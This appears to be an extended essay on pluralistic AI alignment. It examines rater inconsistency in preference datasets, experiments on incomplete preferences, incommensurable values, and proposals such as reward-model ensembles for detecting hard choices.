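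Both medians probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20 percent and probably comes from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix, 55 percent of which were inconsistent. The researchers also matched prompts without requiring the answers to match. Of the 135 inconsistent PRISM pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers. A rater who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a poor answer to the same question therefore counts as inconsistent, although her scores do not conflict.

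The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differed in substance. For example, one prompt asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and its partner asked for a more graphic version. By the definitions in the appendix, raters gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

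The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they are a better test. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of the 281 judgments of these pairs, and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average scores for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording affected the group too. The prompts may not be quite equivalent, though, because ignoring an alarm could sound more reckless than suppressing a shutdown mechanism.

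### Four categories of response

The strictest test in the PRISM analysis used 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no real opinion. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
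- A constructed preference is a judgment that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater who did not read properly. An answer that merely repeated the user's question received 47 and 1.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, which may still be unsettled. The only example was a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, which one rater scored 63 and 85.

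The table shows how the categories varied with the content of the prompt.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
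| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern partly results from the method. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely because its content gave nobody a reason to hold a preference, so greetings were bound to fall into that category. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that an extreme non-attitude can look exactly like an unstable constructed preference. The 44 cases also cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the analysis left out repeated items that received similar scores both times.

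Ghafouri and colleagues have no separate category for a rater who is torn between values. The Kanye case is probably the closest to conflict within a person, since one person could find the reply both fair and evasive because it took no side. But a rater could also give the same two scores because she read the reply more carefully on one occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to interpret constructed preferences with caution and improve their questions, and they reserve pluralistic methods for genuine preferences. A better question would help a rater who was reacting to the wording, but the daughter with the job offer might still be torn.

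The analysis would also miss a torn rater who gave an answer 50 points both times, since it starts from cases where the scores differ. As the researchers point out, it would not detect a rater who consistently applies an unusual meaning of "helpful" either.

They reject inattention as the explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. This suggests carelessness is not the whole explanation, but someone can pass an attention check and still skim a dull exchange of greetings. Raters' age, income, politics and psychological traits also did not predict much.

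### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to study the effect of inconsistency on harm labels. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They then divided it by the variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random. Suppose a rater's scores for privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets of her scores have a variance of 600. Her ratio is 0.5, which suggests that she treats privacy prompts alike. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

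Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters with above-median ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the high-ratio raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. They simulated the small panels that developers often use, with five raters each, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half, but it does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent.

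The result shows that the choice of raters can change safety labels. It is weaker evidence that the removed raters lacked real preferences, because the ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same answer again. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones gets a higher ratio than one who scores them all at 95. Filtering by this ratio would therefore tend to keep raters who give uniform scores, which may partly explain why the remaining raters were stricter. It could also remove a rater who values both curiosity and caution and decides each case on its details. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

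### Accepting several answers

People often approve more than one answer when they are allowed to. In *Hidden Consensus*, twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to prompts on local matters such as religion, labour and language. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. The final data covered 107 prompts and 321 judgments, where a judgment is one rater's verdicts on all three answers to a prompt.

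Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79 percent) had at least two answers that a majority of raters accepted. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most popular answer would have discarded another that most raters also accepted. Individual raters accepted more than one answer in 225 of the 321 judgments (70 percent). They accepted two answers in 140 cases, all three in 85, one in 90 and none in 6.

The group result implies little about individual raters. If two of three raters accept one answer and two of three accept another, at least one rater must have accepted both, but the other two may each have accepted only one. So the 79 percent figure could hold for prompts even if a much smaller share of raters approved several answers.

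Both percentages also depend heavily on how lenient the raters were. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65 percent. If they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers, and about 72 percent of individual judgments would have included more than one acceptance. Both figures are close to those observed. The raters' written reasons show that they were not choosing at random, but the percentages alone are not enough to show that two accepted answers to a prompt reflected two coherent points of view. The researchers meant the three answers to take different positions, but on sensitive prompts the models sometimes gave similar, cautious replies, which would make it easy to accept several.

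Accepting two answers is different from being unable to rank them. The daughter might find both the job answer and the father answer acceptable and still be certain which she preferred. She might also reject both because neither took her dilemma seriously. In one example, raters accepted an answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle with career obligations. They evidently recognized a conflict of values in the question, but they could still have had a firm view on how to resolve it.

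### When principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied how raters use their discretion when the principles that might guide them conflict. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of two answers, if either, was favoured by each of 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. The pairs of answers came from Anthropic's human preference data on harmlessness and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

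At least two principles favoured different answers in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. The researchers calculated how often the human label agreed with each principle when it conflicted with another. For example, if the label favoured the less cruel answer in 80 of 100 conflicts between rejecting cruelty and being helpful, rejecting cruelty would score 0.8 against helpfulness. They used these scores to estimate an overall ranking, much as chess ratings are computed from wins and losses. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, and being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, though no principle won every conflict.

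Buyl and colleagues treat all the labels in a dataset as the work of one "human annotator", so the scores cannot show whether individual raters weigh principles case by case or different raters disagree with one another. A developer who knows which rater gave each label could calculate scores for each person, but many raters would have judged too few conflicts for a reliable estimate.

Even when no principles conflicted, human labels contradicted them in 29 percent of pairs in the Anthropic data and in 14 to 20 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether raters were judging overall preference, helpfulness or safety. Buyl and colleagues call these judgments arbitrary. Some may be careless, but a rater may have cared about something missing from the list of principles, or GPT-4o may have misapplied one. GPT-4o's own overall preferences contradicted the consensus of the principles less than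 1 percent of the time, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o having also applied the principles.

### Experiments on people who cannot rank two options

Economists have tried to tell whether someone is torn between two options or indifferent by offering an alternative to choosing. They reason that someone who finds the options equally good loses nothing by picking one, so she has no reason to pay to avoid the choice.

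In *Are Preferences Complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people choose between gambles and sums of money, or postpone the choice for a small fee. An indifferent person would save the fee by choosing at once. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. The same test for the daughter would be whether she would pay ten pounds to keep the job offer open for another week. She might pay because she was torn, or because she expected to learn something that week. Gambles with known odds leave less to learn, but people may still postpone because they expect their mood to change or dislike deciding.

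Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked participants to choose between a prospect with unknown odds and each of a series of prospects whose known chance of winning rose step by step. Participants could also leave the choice to a random device. Under standard theory, a person is indifferent at no more than one point in such a series, since any improvement should break the tie. Many participants used the random device at several points. The experiment is a version of the small-improvement test, and the range over which someone leaves the choice to chance indicates how wide her zone of indecision is. But some people may be able to rank the two prospects and still prefer a random choice as a way to hedge.

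Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) reported more direct evidence of deliberate randomizing in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They asked people the same question several times in a row and told them that it would be repeated. About seven in ten still changed their answer at least once, mostly on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. Forgetting cannot explain this, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within a few seconds. Some participants also paid a small fee to have a coin tossed for them, which an indifferent person has no reason to do. A rater can therefore contradict herself on purpose when she judges the same pair repeatedly, perhaps to choose each option some of the time. Such behaviour does not establish that her preferences are incomplete. Someone might prefer a mixture of two gambles to both of them and still be able to rank all three, which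 would violate the independence axiom but not completeness.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they could not rank two gambles. They paid each person based on preferences estimated from her answers, so she had a reason to answer honestly. About 40 percent of participants said they could not rank some gambles, though they said so infrequently. The share was similar whether or not the odds were known, which suggests that people were more unsure of their tastes than of the probabilities. People were more inconsistent and reversed their choices more often when they were forced to choose. Judging by indirect signs like these, up to 98 percent of participants may have had incomplete preferences.

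If the same holds for raters, forcing them to choose between two answers creates some of the inconsistency that researchers later find in the data. The gap between 40 and 98 percent also indicates that a "cannot rank" option would miss many people who are unsure, though the higher figure counts reversals as indecision, and some may be mistakes.

Another method lets people choose several items at once. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants received a sum of money and then chose one or more items from each of several menus. At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random. A participant who had chosen everything on that menu received a random item from it. A participant who had chosen only some of the items made a final choice from the menu, and lost part of the money if she picked an item she had left out before. Participants therefore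 had a reason to include every item they might want later, but also to leave out at least one item unless they were happy to receive one at random.

Choices from several menus can distinguish a person who is torn from one who is indifferent. Suppose the daughter chooses both the job and staying from a menu of two, and a later menu adds the same job with a small raise. If she is indifferent, she will now choose only the job with the raise. If she is torn, she will drop the original job but still choose staying. The torn pattern breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, under which someone who once chose the job when staying was available cannot later choose staying and reject the job from a menu that offers both. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) credits Eliaz and Ok with a weaker rule in 2006 that permits this pattern. A careless participant might produce it by accident, but should not do so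 regularly.

### Cycles and changes of method

A person's choices can also be circular. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

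May's explanation was that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. The first partner beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. This rule works like a majority vote, and like a vote among people, it can produce circular preferences. Random errors, or a new weighting chosen at random for each pair, do not explain the pattern well, because some circles should then have run the other way, and all 17 ran in the same direction.

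The students were not necessarily torn, since each may have applied the rule without hesitation. A cycle means that no single ranking fits a person's choices, while incompleteness means that she does not rank some pairs at all. The set of permissible weightings used earlier allows unranked pairs but not cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports both cycles and incompleteness in its data on choice under uncertainty. It argues that no model combining the two in the form economists normally use has yet been tested on data.

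The method of asking can also change what people seem to prefer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) recounts an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which 48 percent of 104 people chose one option over another when asked directly. Another 170 people filled in a missing value to make the two options equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the same option in only 12 percent of cases. The review treats such reversals as evidence that people lack clear preferences about some pairs of options. Because different people answered in the two formats, the experiment does not show which individuals would have answered differently if asked the other way. People who had no opinion, were torn between two qualities or misunderstood the second task could all have contributed to the difference.

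### Evidence that is still missing

Most experiments on incomplete preferences used gambles for money, which have a common unit and little connection with moral values. People may be torn more often when a choice sets ambition against family, because the considerations differ more in kind, but they may also have firmer views about family than about lotteries. The 40 percent in Nielsen and Rigotti's study is therefore not an estimate of how many raters are torn over an AI system's answers.

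The studies of AI raters have the opposite weakness: they use realistic answers but lack the tests that would identify conflict. The memory study had repeats and a middle option, "about the same", which participants chose in 148 of its 821 usable judgments. But that option doesn't separate people who found the answers equally good from people who could not compare them. In PluriHarms, a hundred raters judged the same prompts, but there were no exact repeats. Neither study slightly improved one of two tied answers to see whether raters would then prefer it.

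None of the studies described here gave the same raters all three of the following on questions about conflicting values: repeated pairs, slightly improved answers, and separate options for "equally good" and "cannot rank". So there is no estimate of how much disagreement in preference data comes from torn raters. It is also unknown how often a torn rater sticks to her first choice. To find out, researchers would have to record that she cannot rank two answers, ask her to pick one anyway, and ask again after she has had time to forget her choice.

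## What a model of differences between people leaves out

A mixture of reward functions treats divided judgments as coming from several people, each of whom can rank any two answers. Taylor Sorensen, the lead author of the roadmap to pluralistic alignment, acknowledges in a dissertation that values "can vary between and within individuals". But a person's values could vary in this sense if she ranked the answers one way on Monday and the opposite way on Tuesday, without being torn on either day. A mixture may leave out a person's lack of a ranking, her reasons against the option she chooses, and her part in resolving the conflict. It may also hide the difference between trading off goods within one life and trading one person's good for another's.

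### Having no ranking

The argument about missing rankings has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people have no ranking of some options, and the cause is neither ignorance nor indifference.
2. Everyone in the model has a complete ranking.
3. A system that acts on people's values should treat options they cannot rank differently from options they can.
4. Therefore, a system built on the model will treat some people wrongly, even if it predicts their choices well.

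The third premise is the most disputable, and Wang gives three reasons to accept it. They concern any AI agent that works by optimizing, but they also apply to a model that represents each user as an optimizer.

Wang calls his main reason the blockage problem. Developers who want a system to respect several values usually have to give each value a weight, and often no precise set of weights is correct. For example, our values don't require efficiency and fairness to count for exactly half each. A few moral theories avoid the problem. A pure utilitarian counts only total welfare, and a follower of John Rawls can put basic liberties strictly ahead of economic gains. Wang thinks any more pluralist set of values will have this problem. Data on differences between people do not help, because a person torn between values has no exact weights for the developer to collect.

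If Sartre's student had formed a preference easily, we would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to leave serious decisions to him. Wang expects people to have the same suspicion of an AI agent that never finds a choice hard, and this is the untrustworthiness problem. It is the weakest of his three reasons, because someone who decides quickly may have thought about the question for years and not deserve the suspicion.

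The unreliability problem is that the same recorded choice can have different explanations. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily because she could not rank the two cities, or may have deliberated until she came to prefer it. Wang doubts that a form with an "incommensurable" option would solve this, since few people could reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. A small group of trained experts could, but they would not represent the public. Participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment said that they could not rank certain gambles, which gives some reason to be less pessimistic, though they may not have meant what philosophers mean by incommensurability.

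The best reply is that a near-tie is good enough in practice. A torn user's reward model should give the two answers similar scores, and if neither option is better, a system that picks either makes no mistake. Wang thinks it is fine to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona arbitrarily. He also accepts that a self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice back to the driver, because many must be made too quickly. People have long let ordinary software choose for them without asking it to recognise hard choices, so he does not consider the difference between people and machines a fault in itself. He thinks the problem is more serious with AI because developers design it for more general purposes and supervise it less closely.

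Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept single scores in narrow settings, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. They add that raters mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the user's instructions. This is a narrower question than what would be best for the user overall, and more likely to have a definite answer.

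The reply works less well for the daughter with the job offer, because a torn person's scores are not always close. Suppose again that she accepts any weight on work from 0.4 to 0.6. If the job has a work score of 9.9, she is still torn, even though going leads staying by 0.95 points at the middle weight of 0.5. Yet she definitely prefers the job with the small raise to the same job without it, and that lead is only 0.2 points. So no cutoff on the size of the lead can separate the pairs she can rank from those she cannot.

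### The reasons against the chosen option

If the daughter decides to go, her reasons for staying still matter. They may make her regret reasonable, and they affect what she should do next, such as paying for a carer or coming home if her father has a fall. A score records only which answer ranked higher and by how much, so it leaves out these reasons, which she still needs after she has chosen.

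A model of differences between people still includes the case for staying, but as someone else's preference. An algorithm that sorts raters into groups might put the daughter with the career-minded raters. That group's reward function may give a low score to an answer that helps her look after her father from abroad, although she would value it highly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a developer who doesn't know people's reasons is unlikely to predict their preferences in new situations. Suppose two women choose the job answer, one because her career matters more to her and the other because her father begged her to go. If both fathers then ask their daughters to stay, only the second woman has lost her reason for going. A reward model trained only on their identical choices would score the answers the same way for both women.

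Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a human decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the first stage, a separate procedure for each value rates or ranks the options. The second combines these results into an overall ranking where it can, sometimes with a justification for the trade-off, and leaves the remaining options unranked. In the third, the person acts on whatever ranking she has. They think some values are more than simple features that a network can read off an answer. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped her do it. They offer the three stages as a description of people, not as a design for AI systems.

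One can reply that a reward model only has to guide the choice between answers, and that the answer can give the reasons, just as a written opinion can explain a court's one-word verdict. Wang concedes that an advanced language model, when asked about a hard choice, will probably describe it as hard and explain which option is better in which respect. The daughter could then read the case for both sides, even if the reward model had reduced everything to one number.

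This reply answers the complaint that users never hear the reasons, provided that the developer shows raters such answers, not only one-sided ones, and the raters reward them. But the stated reasons may not have influenced the recommendation. *The Specification Trap* points out that "transparency" can mean giving a clear explanation or giving one that faithfully represents how the system reached its answer. Training for clear explanations may not produce faithful ones. The reply also doesn't help predict what the two women will do when their fathers change their minds.

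### Who settles a hard choice

Chang believes that when options are on a par, a person can settle the choice by committing herself to one of them. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarizes a talk Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025. In Chang's example, a woman commits to some feature of a life with Harry, and this makes him the best partner for her, although Tom and Dick were on a par with him before. For a woman who drifts into a life with Harry without committing to it, all three men remain on a par. Chang thinks that what people do in hard choices largely determines the values they have afterwards.

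If commitment gives someone a new reason, and only she can make the commitment, a machine can at best predict it. Cheng reports that Chang thinks acting on the prediction is not enough, and that a machine's values will diverge from a person's if the person never commits. On this view, the daughter's personalized reward model could correctly predict that she would commit to the job and still be wrong to treat the job as better before she did.

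Personalization can also turn arbitrary picks into firm advice. Suppose the daughter could not rank the options in eight earlier dilemmas between work and family, so she picked at random. There is a 73 percent chance that she chose one side at least five times. If she chose work five times and family three times, a model fitted only to those choices would score the work answer about 0.51 points higher. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 for drifting from the starting model, the best-fitting language model would multiply the starting odds of the work answer by about 165. If she followed its advice, her record would contain another choice of work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a similar worry about AI systems that push people towards the careers the systems rank highest, although the people have not yet formed a preference.

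In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, Ruth Chang argues that the loss is not small even if the system goes wrong only in hard cases. She compares AI to well-meaning parents who decide which career their child should have, whom she should marry and where she should live. Each decision may be reasonable, but a child who always followed them would give up part of her agency and become the person her parents wanted. Chang thinks letting AI play this role would be worse.

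But people often delegate choices without giving up their agency. They let a friend pick the restaurant or ask a colleague which of two jobs to take, and deciding to trust someone's advice is also a choice. The parents in Chang's example impose their plans, while the daughter asked for help and can reject the answer. An assistant can also ask her what matters most to her before recommending anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a good assistant does not pretend to know which option is better in a hard choice, and that it helps the person make their own informed decision.

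Using past choices may even be a way to respect commitments. If the daughter promised her mother years ago to look after her father, and has turned down two jobs since, then on Chang's own theory she has a reason to stay that other people lack. A model that learned this from her record would serve her better than one that ignored it. But a list of choices does not show which were commitments, which were arbitrary and which she drifted into.

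Chang's theory is open to question. If the daughter can create a reason to go by committing to the job, it is not obvious why she could not cancel that reason the next morning by committing to her father. Wang also objects that Chang takes for granted that machines must face hard choices to share our values and choose for us. He thinks her definition of hard choices is a poor standard for algorithms because it depends on a person's reasons for acting, and in his view algorithms do not respond to reasons at all.

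The worry about personalization does not depend on the whole theory. Wang agrees with Chang that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, by which he means forming a preference where they had none, without learning any new facts. Picking arbitrarily leaves them without a preference. A daughter who immediately receives a confident recommendation may never deliberate in this way, whether or not doing so would have created a new reason. An assistant that asks her first avoids the problem, but the developer has to know when it should ask.

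### One life and many lives

A weighted sum has the same form whether the weights apply to one person's values or to different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that many researchers use to justify adding up people's preferences. It assumes that every person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI system does too, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. If people also share the same beliefs, the system's utility must be

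U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where U₁ to Uₙ are the people's utilities and the weights do not depend on x. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who was neutral about risk and had an equal chance of becoming any of these people would choose the highest average.

Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept a loss now, such as a painful visit to the dentist, for a larger gain later, because she will enjoy the gain herself. Utilitarians apply the same principle to a whole society, where one person may bear the loss while another gets the gain. Rawls concluded that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. Robert Nozick made a related argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people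 with their own lives. Rawls inferred that social institutions should give special attention to the worst off, while Nozick inferred that individuals have rights that nobody may violate to benefit others.

To see why the distinction matters for a reward model, suppose that the daughter's work and family scores instead describe how well two people do under three policies.

| Option | Two scores | Equal-weight average | Lower score |
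|---|---|---|---|
| Going | 8, 3 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Staying | 4, 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Holding the job for a year | 5.5, 5 | 5.25 | 5 |

Averaging ranks the compromise last, while a rule that protects whoever does worst ranks it first. If the scores belong to two people, the one who scored 3 can reasonably complain that the other's gain came from her loss. If they belong to the daughter's work and family life, nobody has that complaint, and the protective rule would push her towards a compromise she may not want. A developer therefore needs to know whether two reward functions represent two people or two of one person's values, and cannot tell from anonymous forced choices.

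Her dilemma also extends beyond her own life, because her father's interests are at stake. Her loyalty to him is one of her values, but his need for care is a separate claim that does not weaken if she cares less.

A defender of these models can reply that they keep people separate better than a single reward model does. A mixture stores each group's reward function, so the developer can still choose between averaging and protecting the worst-off group. A chatbot can also give different users different answers, so it often doesn't need to trade one person's good for another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise see little harm in people using systems aligned with their own goals when this hardly burdens others.

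The objection still applies when one rule has to cover everybody or when an answer affects third parties. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Averaging their votes is a reasonable way to learn what users enjoy, but there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto over whether the system should generate the stories. A developer may also use averaging as a practical procedure for making decisions without treating it as the standard for whether those decisions are right.

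One can also question how sharp the boundary between lives is. The daughter at sixty may regret what she chose at thirty, and one could treat her younger and older selves as separate parties whose preferences need balancing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this approach but point out that it requires deciding how much weight to give past, present and future selves, and that it ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person. The second difficulty supports Rawls, because it suggests that trade-offs over time within one life differ from trade-offs between people.

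### If a ranking exists after all

Some philosophers would reject the premise that the daughter has no ranking to find. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that values support one another when we understand them properly. In one of his examples, a colleague asks for comments on a bad draft of a book, and any comments seem bound to be either cruel or dishonest. Dworkin thought we should respond by working out more carefully what honesty and kindness require, and that the conflict may then disappear. He also held that someone who fails to find a right answer is entitled only to be uncertain, because the claim that there is none needs its own argument.

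On this view, the daughter needs to think more about what loyalty and a successful career involve. Epistemicists, who believe that a ranking exists but that we cannot tell what it is, would also describe her as uncertain. Wang calls epistemicism a minority position and disagrees with it but does not argue against it.

If Dworkin or the epistemicists are right, pooling many raters' judgments is easier to defend. When a question has a correct answer, and independent raters are each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is probably right. This argument is hard to apply to the daughter, because the right answer for her may depend on facts about her life that raters do not know, and pooling would not help her if the raters split evenly.

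The other omissions remain even if a ranking exists. Dworkin's method of resolving conflicts is to examine the reasons on both sides, so a score that drops those reasons leaves out what he thought we need. He also held that each person has a special responsibility for identifying what would make her own life a success, which gives the daughter a part in the decision even if there is a right answer. The separateness of persons is a claim about how to treat different people, and it holds whether or not their values conflict.

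### How far the broader critiques reach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the most developed case against making preferences the target of AI alignment. They describe their paper as a critical review with relatively brief arguments, and they do not claim to settle any particular question. They would still use preference data as evidence of people's values. But they propose that developers align each system with norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, one such norm would be to leave hard choices to the user.

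Wang objects that these norms can conflict too. A good assistant should be candid and respect the user's autonomy, but if it tells the daughter frankly that her father sounds lonely, it may influence a decision that it is supposed to leave to her. Wang also expects preference data to remain important, since they are abundant and the alternatives tend to be less democratic because they rely more on experts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate that people may not agree on the norms, but think it would still be easier to agree on some principles than on one scale for ranking all outcomes.

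*The Specification Trap* argues more broadly against optimizing a system towards any fixed representation of values. It combines three claims: facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, plural values are hard to put into one consistent formula, and deploying AI changes what words such as "consent" mean, so any fixed formula becomes outdated. The author holds that the known solutions to each problem undermine one another. For example, a developer can keep several objectives separate to respect pluralism, but their meaning will then shift as people use the system.

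The absence of a common measure for a person's values does not imply that the person lacks a complete ranking of options, because people can often rank options without a common unit. The argument about pluralism therefore needs the further premise that some options are unranked.

The paper also objects that RLHF resolves conflicts "by counting heads", which it says forces incommensurable values onto a common scale. Counting votes requires only a choice from each voter, not a common scale for values. The paper conflates two other objections to counting. If voters are sure of their views, the objection is that counting may be unfair to the minority, which concerns relations between people. If voters are torn, the objection is that their votes do not express a preference.

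The paper's strongest point is that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem. When the system has to act, someone must apply a weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. However, people face the same three options, and so would the systems the paper recommends, which keep revising their values and concepts through contact with people. The author describes this approach as a way of living with pluralism, not a solution to it, and admits that nobody yet knows whether such systems are achievable and that an unforeseen fixed approach might avoid the trap. The author also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, so the argument gives developers little reason to abandon reward models for ordinary uses.

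### Who may decide

Studying only the conflict within people also misses differences between them. In the college chatbot example, the better-off and the poorer students want different answers, but neither group needs to be conflicted about what it wants. A developer who looked only for inner conflict would find none, and the chatbot would still fail the poorer students because they were outnumbered.

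Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar danger in judgments of harm. If most raters do not notice that an image is sexually demeaning or that a phrase is antisemitic, a model trained on their judgments will miss it too, even if it represents each rater's views accurately. They suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, or in some cases all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. One justification is fairness, and another is that the people affected tend to know more about the harm.

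Kasirzadeh separates two levels of decision in any pluralistic project. First-order choices concern the values themselves. In her talk, she lists what to count as a value, which population to draw values from, whether to measure them by comparing answers or by stating principles, and how to aggregate the results and resolve conflicts. Second-order choices concern who has legitimate authority to make the first-order choices, and through what process. She found that developers usually make first-order choices based on assumptions about legitimacy that they neither state nor justify.

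In a related paper, Kasirzadeh argues that projects that collect values from the public, instead of relying only on the developer's, can still fall short of democratic legitimacy. Legitimacy becomes harder to assess as researchers replace human raters with synthetic data and with language models that act as judges, a practice Smart and colleagues describe.

A model of conflict within one person also raises the second-order question of who decides which weightings are permissible. Someone has to decide, for example, that a weight of 0.4 on work is reasonable and 0.2 is not. If the developer decides, the model may classify a daughter who gives up everything for her father as unreasonable, because few people in the developer's circle would do so. If the raters decide, a majority may exclude the weightings of a religious or cultural minority.

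The idea of a hard choice can also protect people in power. Suppose a company has to choose between a cheap system that works badly for speakers of minority languages and a more expensive one that serves everybody. Its managers may sincerely feel torn between cost and fairness, conclude that either choice is permissible, and pick the cheap system. To them this may resemble the daughter's dilemma, but the speakers whom the system serves badly had no part in the choice. Kasirzadeh denies that any single implementation of pluralism is correct, so on her account even an accurate model of the managers' conflict would not settle whether the decision was theirs to make.

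## Proposals for representing both kinds of conflict

A system has to detect hard choices before it can treat them differently from easy ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect them, most of which exist only as concepts or simulations.

### An ensemble that must agree

Wang suggests building an AI agent from several reward models that score the same objectives but give them slightly different weights. The agent would prefer an option only if every model scored it higher. If every model scored two options equally, the agent would treat them as equal, and if the models disagreed, it would report that the choice is hard. Ordinary ensembles instead combine their models by voting or averaging. The idea for Wang's agent comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury of permissible rankings.

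The table shows what such an agent would do for the daughter with the job offer if its three models weighted work at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The figures are the winning option's lead under each model.

| Choice | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going or staying | Staying by 0.8 | Tie | Going by 0.8 | Hard choice |
| Going with a small raise or staying | Staying by 0.64 | Going by 0.2 | Going by 1.04 | Hard choice |
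| Going with or without the small raise | Raise by 0.16 | Raise by 0.2 | Raise by 0.24 | Raise |
| Going with a much better job or staying | Going by 0.4 | Going by 1.5 | Going by 2.6 | Going |
| Two restaurant tips that differ by a comma | Tie | Tie | Tie | Equal |

The agent passes the small-improvement test. Wang presents the design as a conceptual exploration and has not tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. If the models are weighted sums, though, the extra cost could be small, because the developer can score each answer for work and family once and then apply any number of weightings.

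Relying on exact ties is a problem in practice because small differences between trained networks can look like a hard choice. If two versions of a restaurant tip differ only by a comma, three networks might put one version ahead by 0.01, behind by 0.02 and ahead by 0.01, and the agent would then report a hard choice. The developer could treat leads below some tolerance as ties. She also has to choose the weights, which again raises the questions of who decides what is reasonable and whether forced choices can reveal a person's range.

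Engineers already treat disagreement within an ensemble of reward models as a warning, but it usually means that data are missing. Suppose a developer trains one reward model five times from different random starting points, on data with many questions about jobs and none about ageing parents. The five models will probably agree on ordinary career questions. On the daughter's question they have to extrapolate, and three might favour going while two favour staying. A developer who saw only the scores could not distinguish this disagreement from a conflict between work and family.

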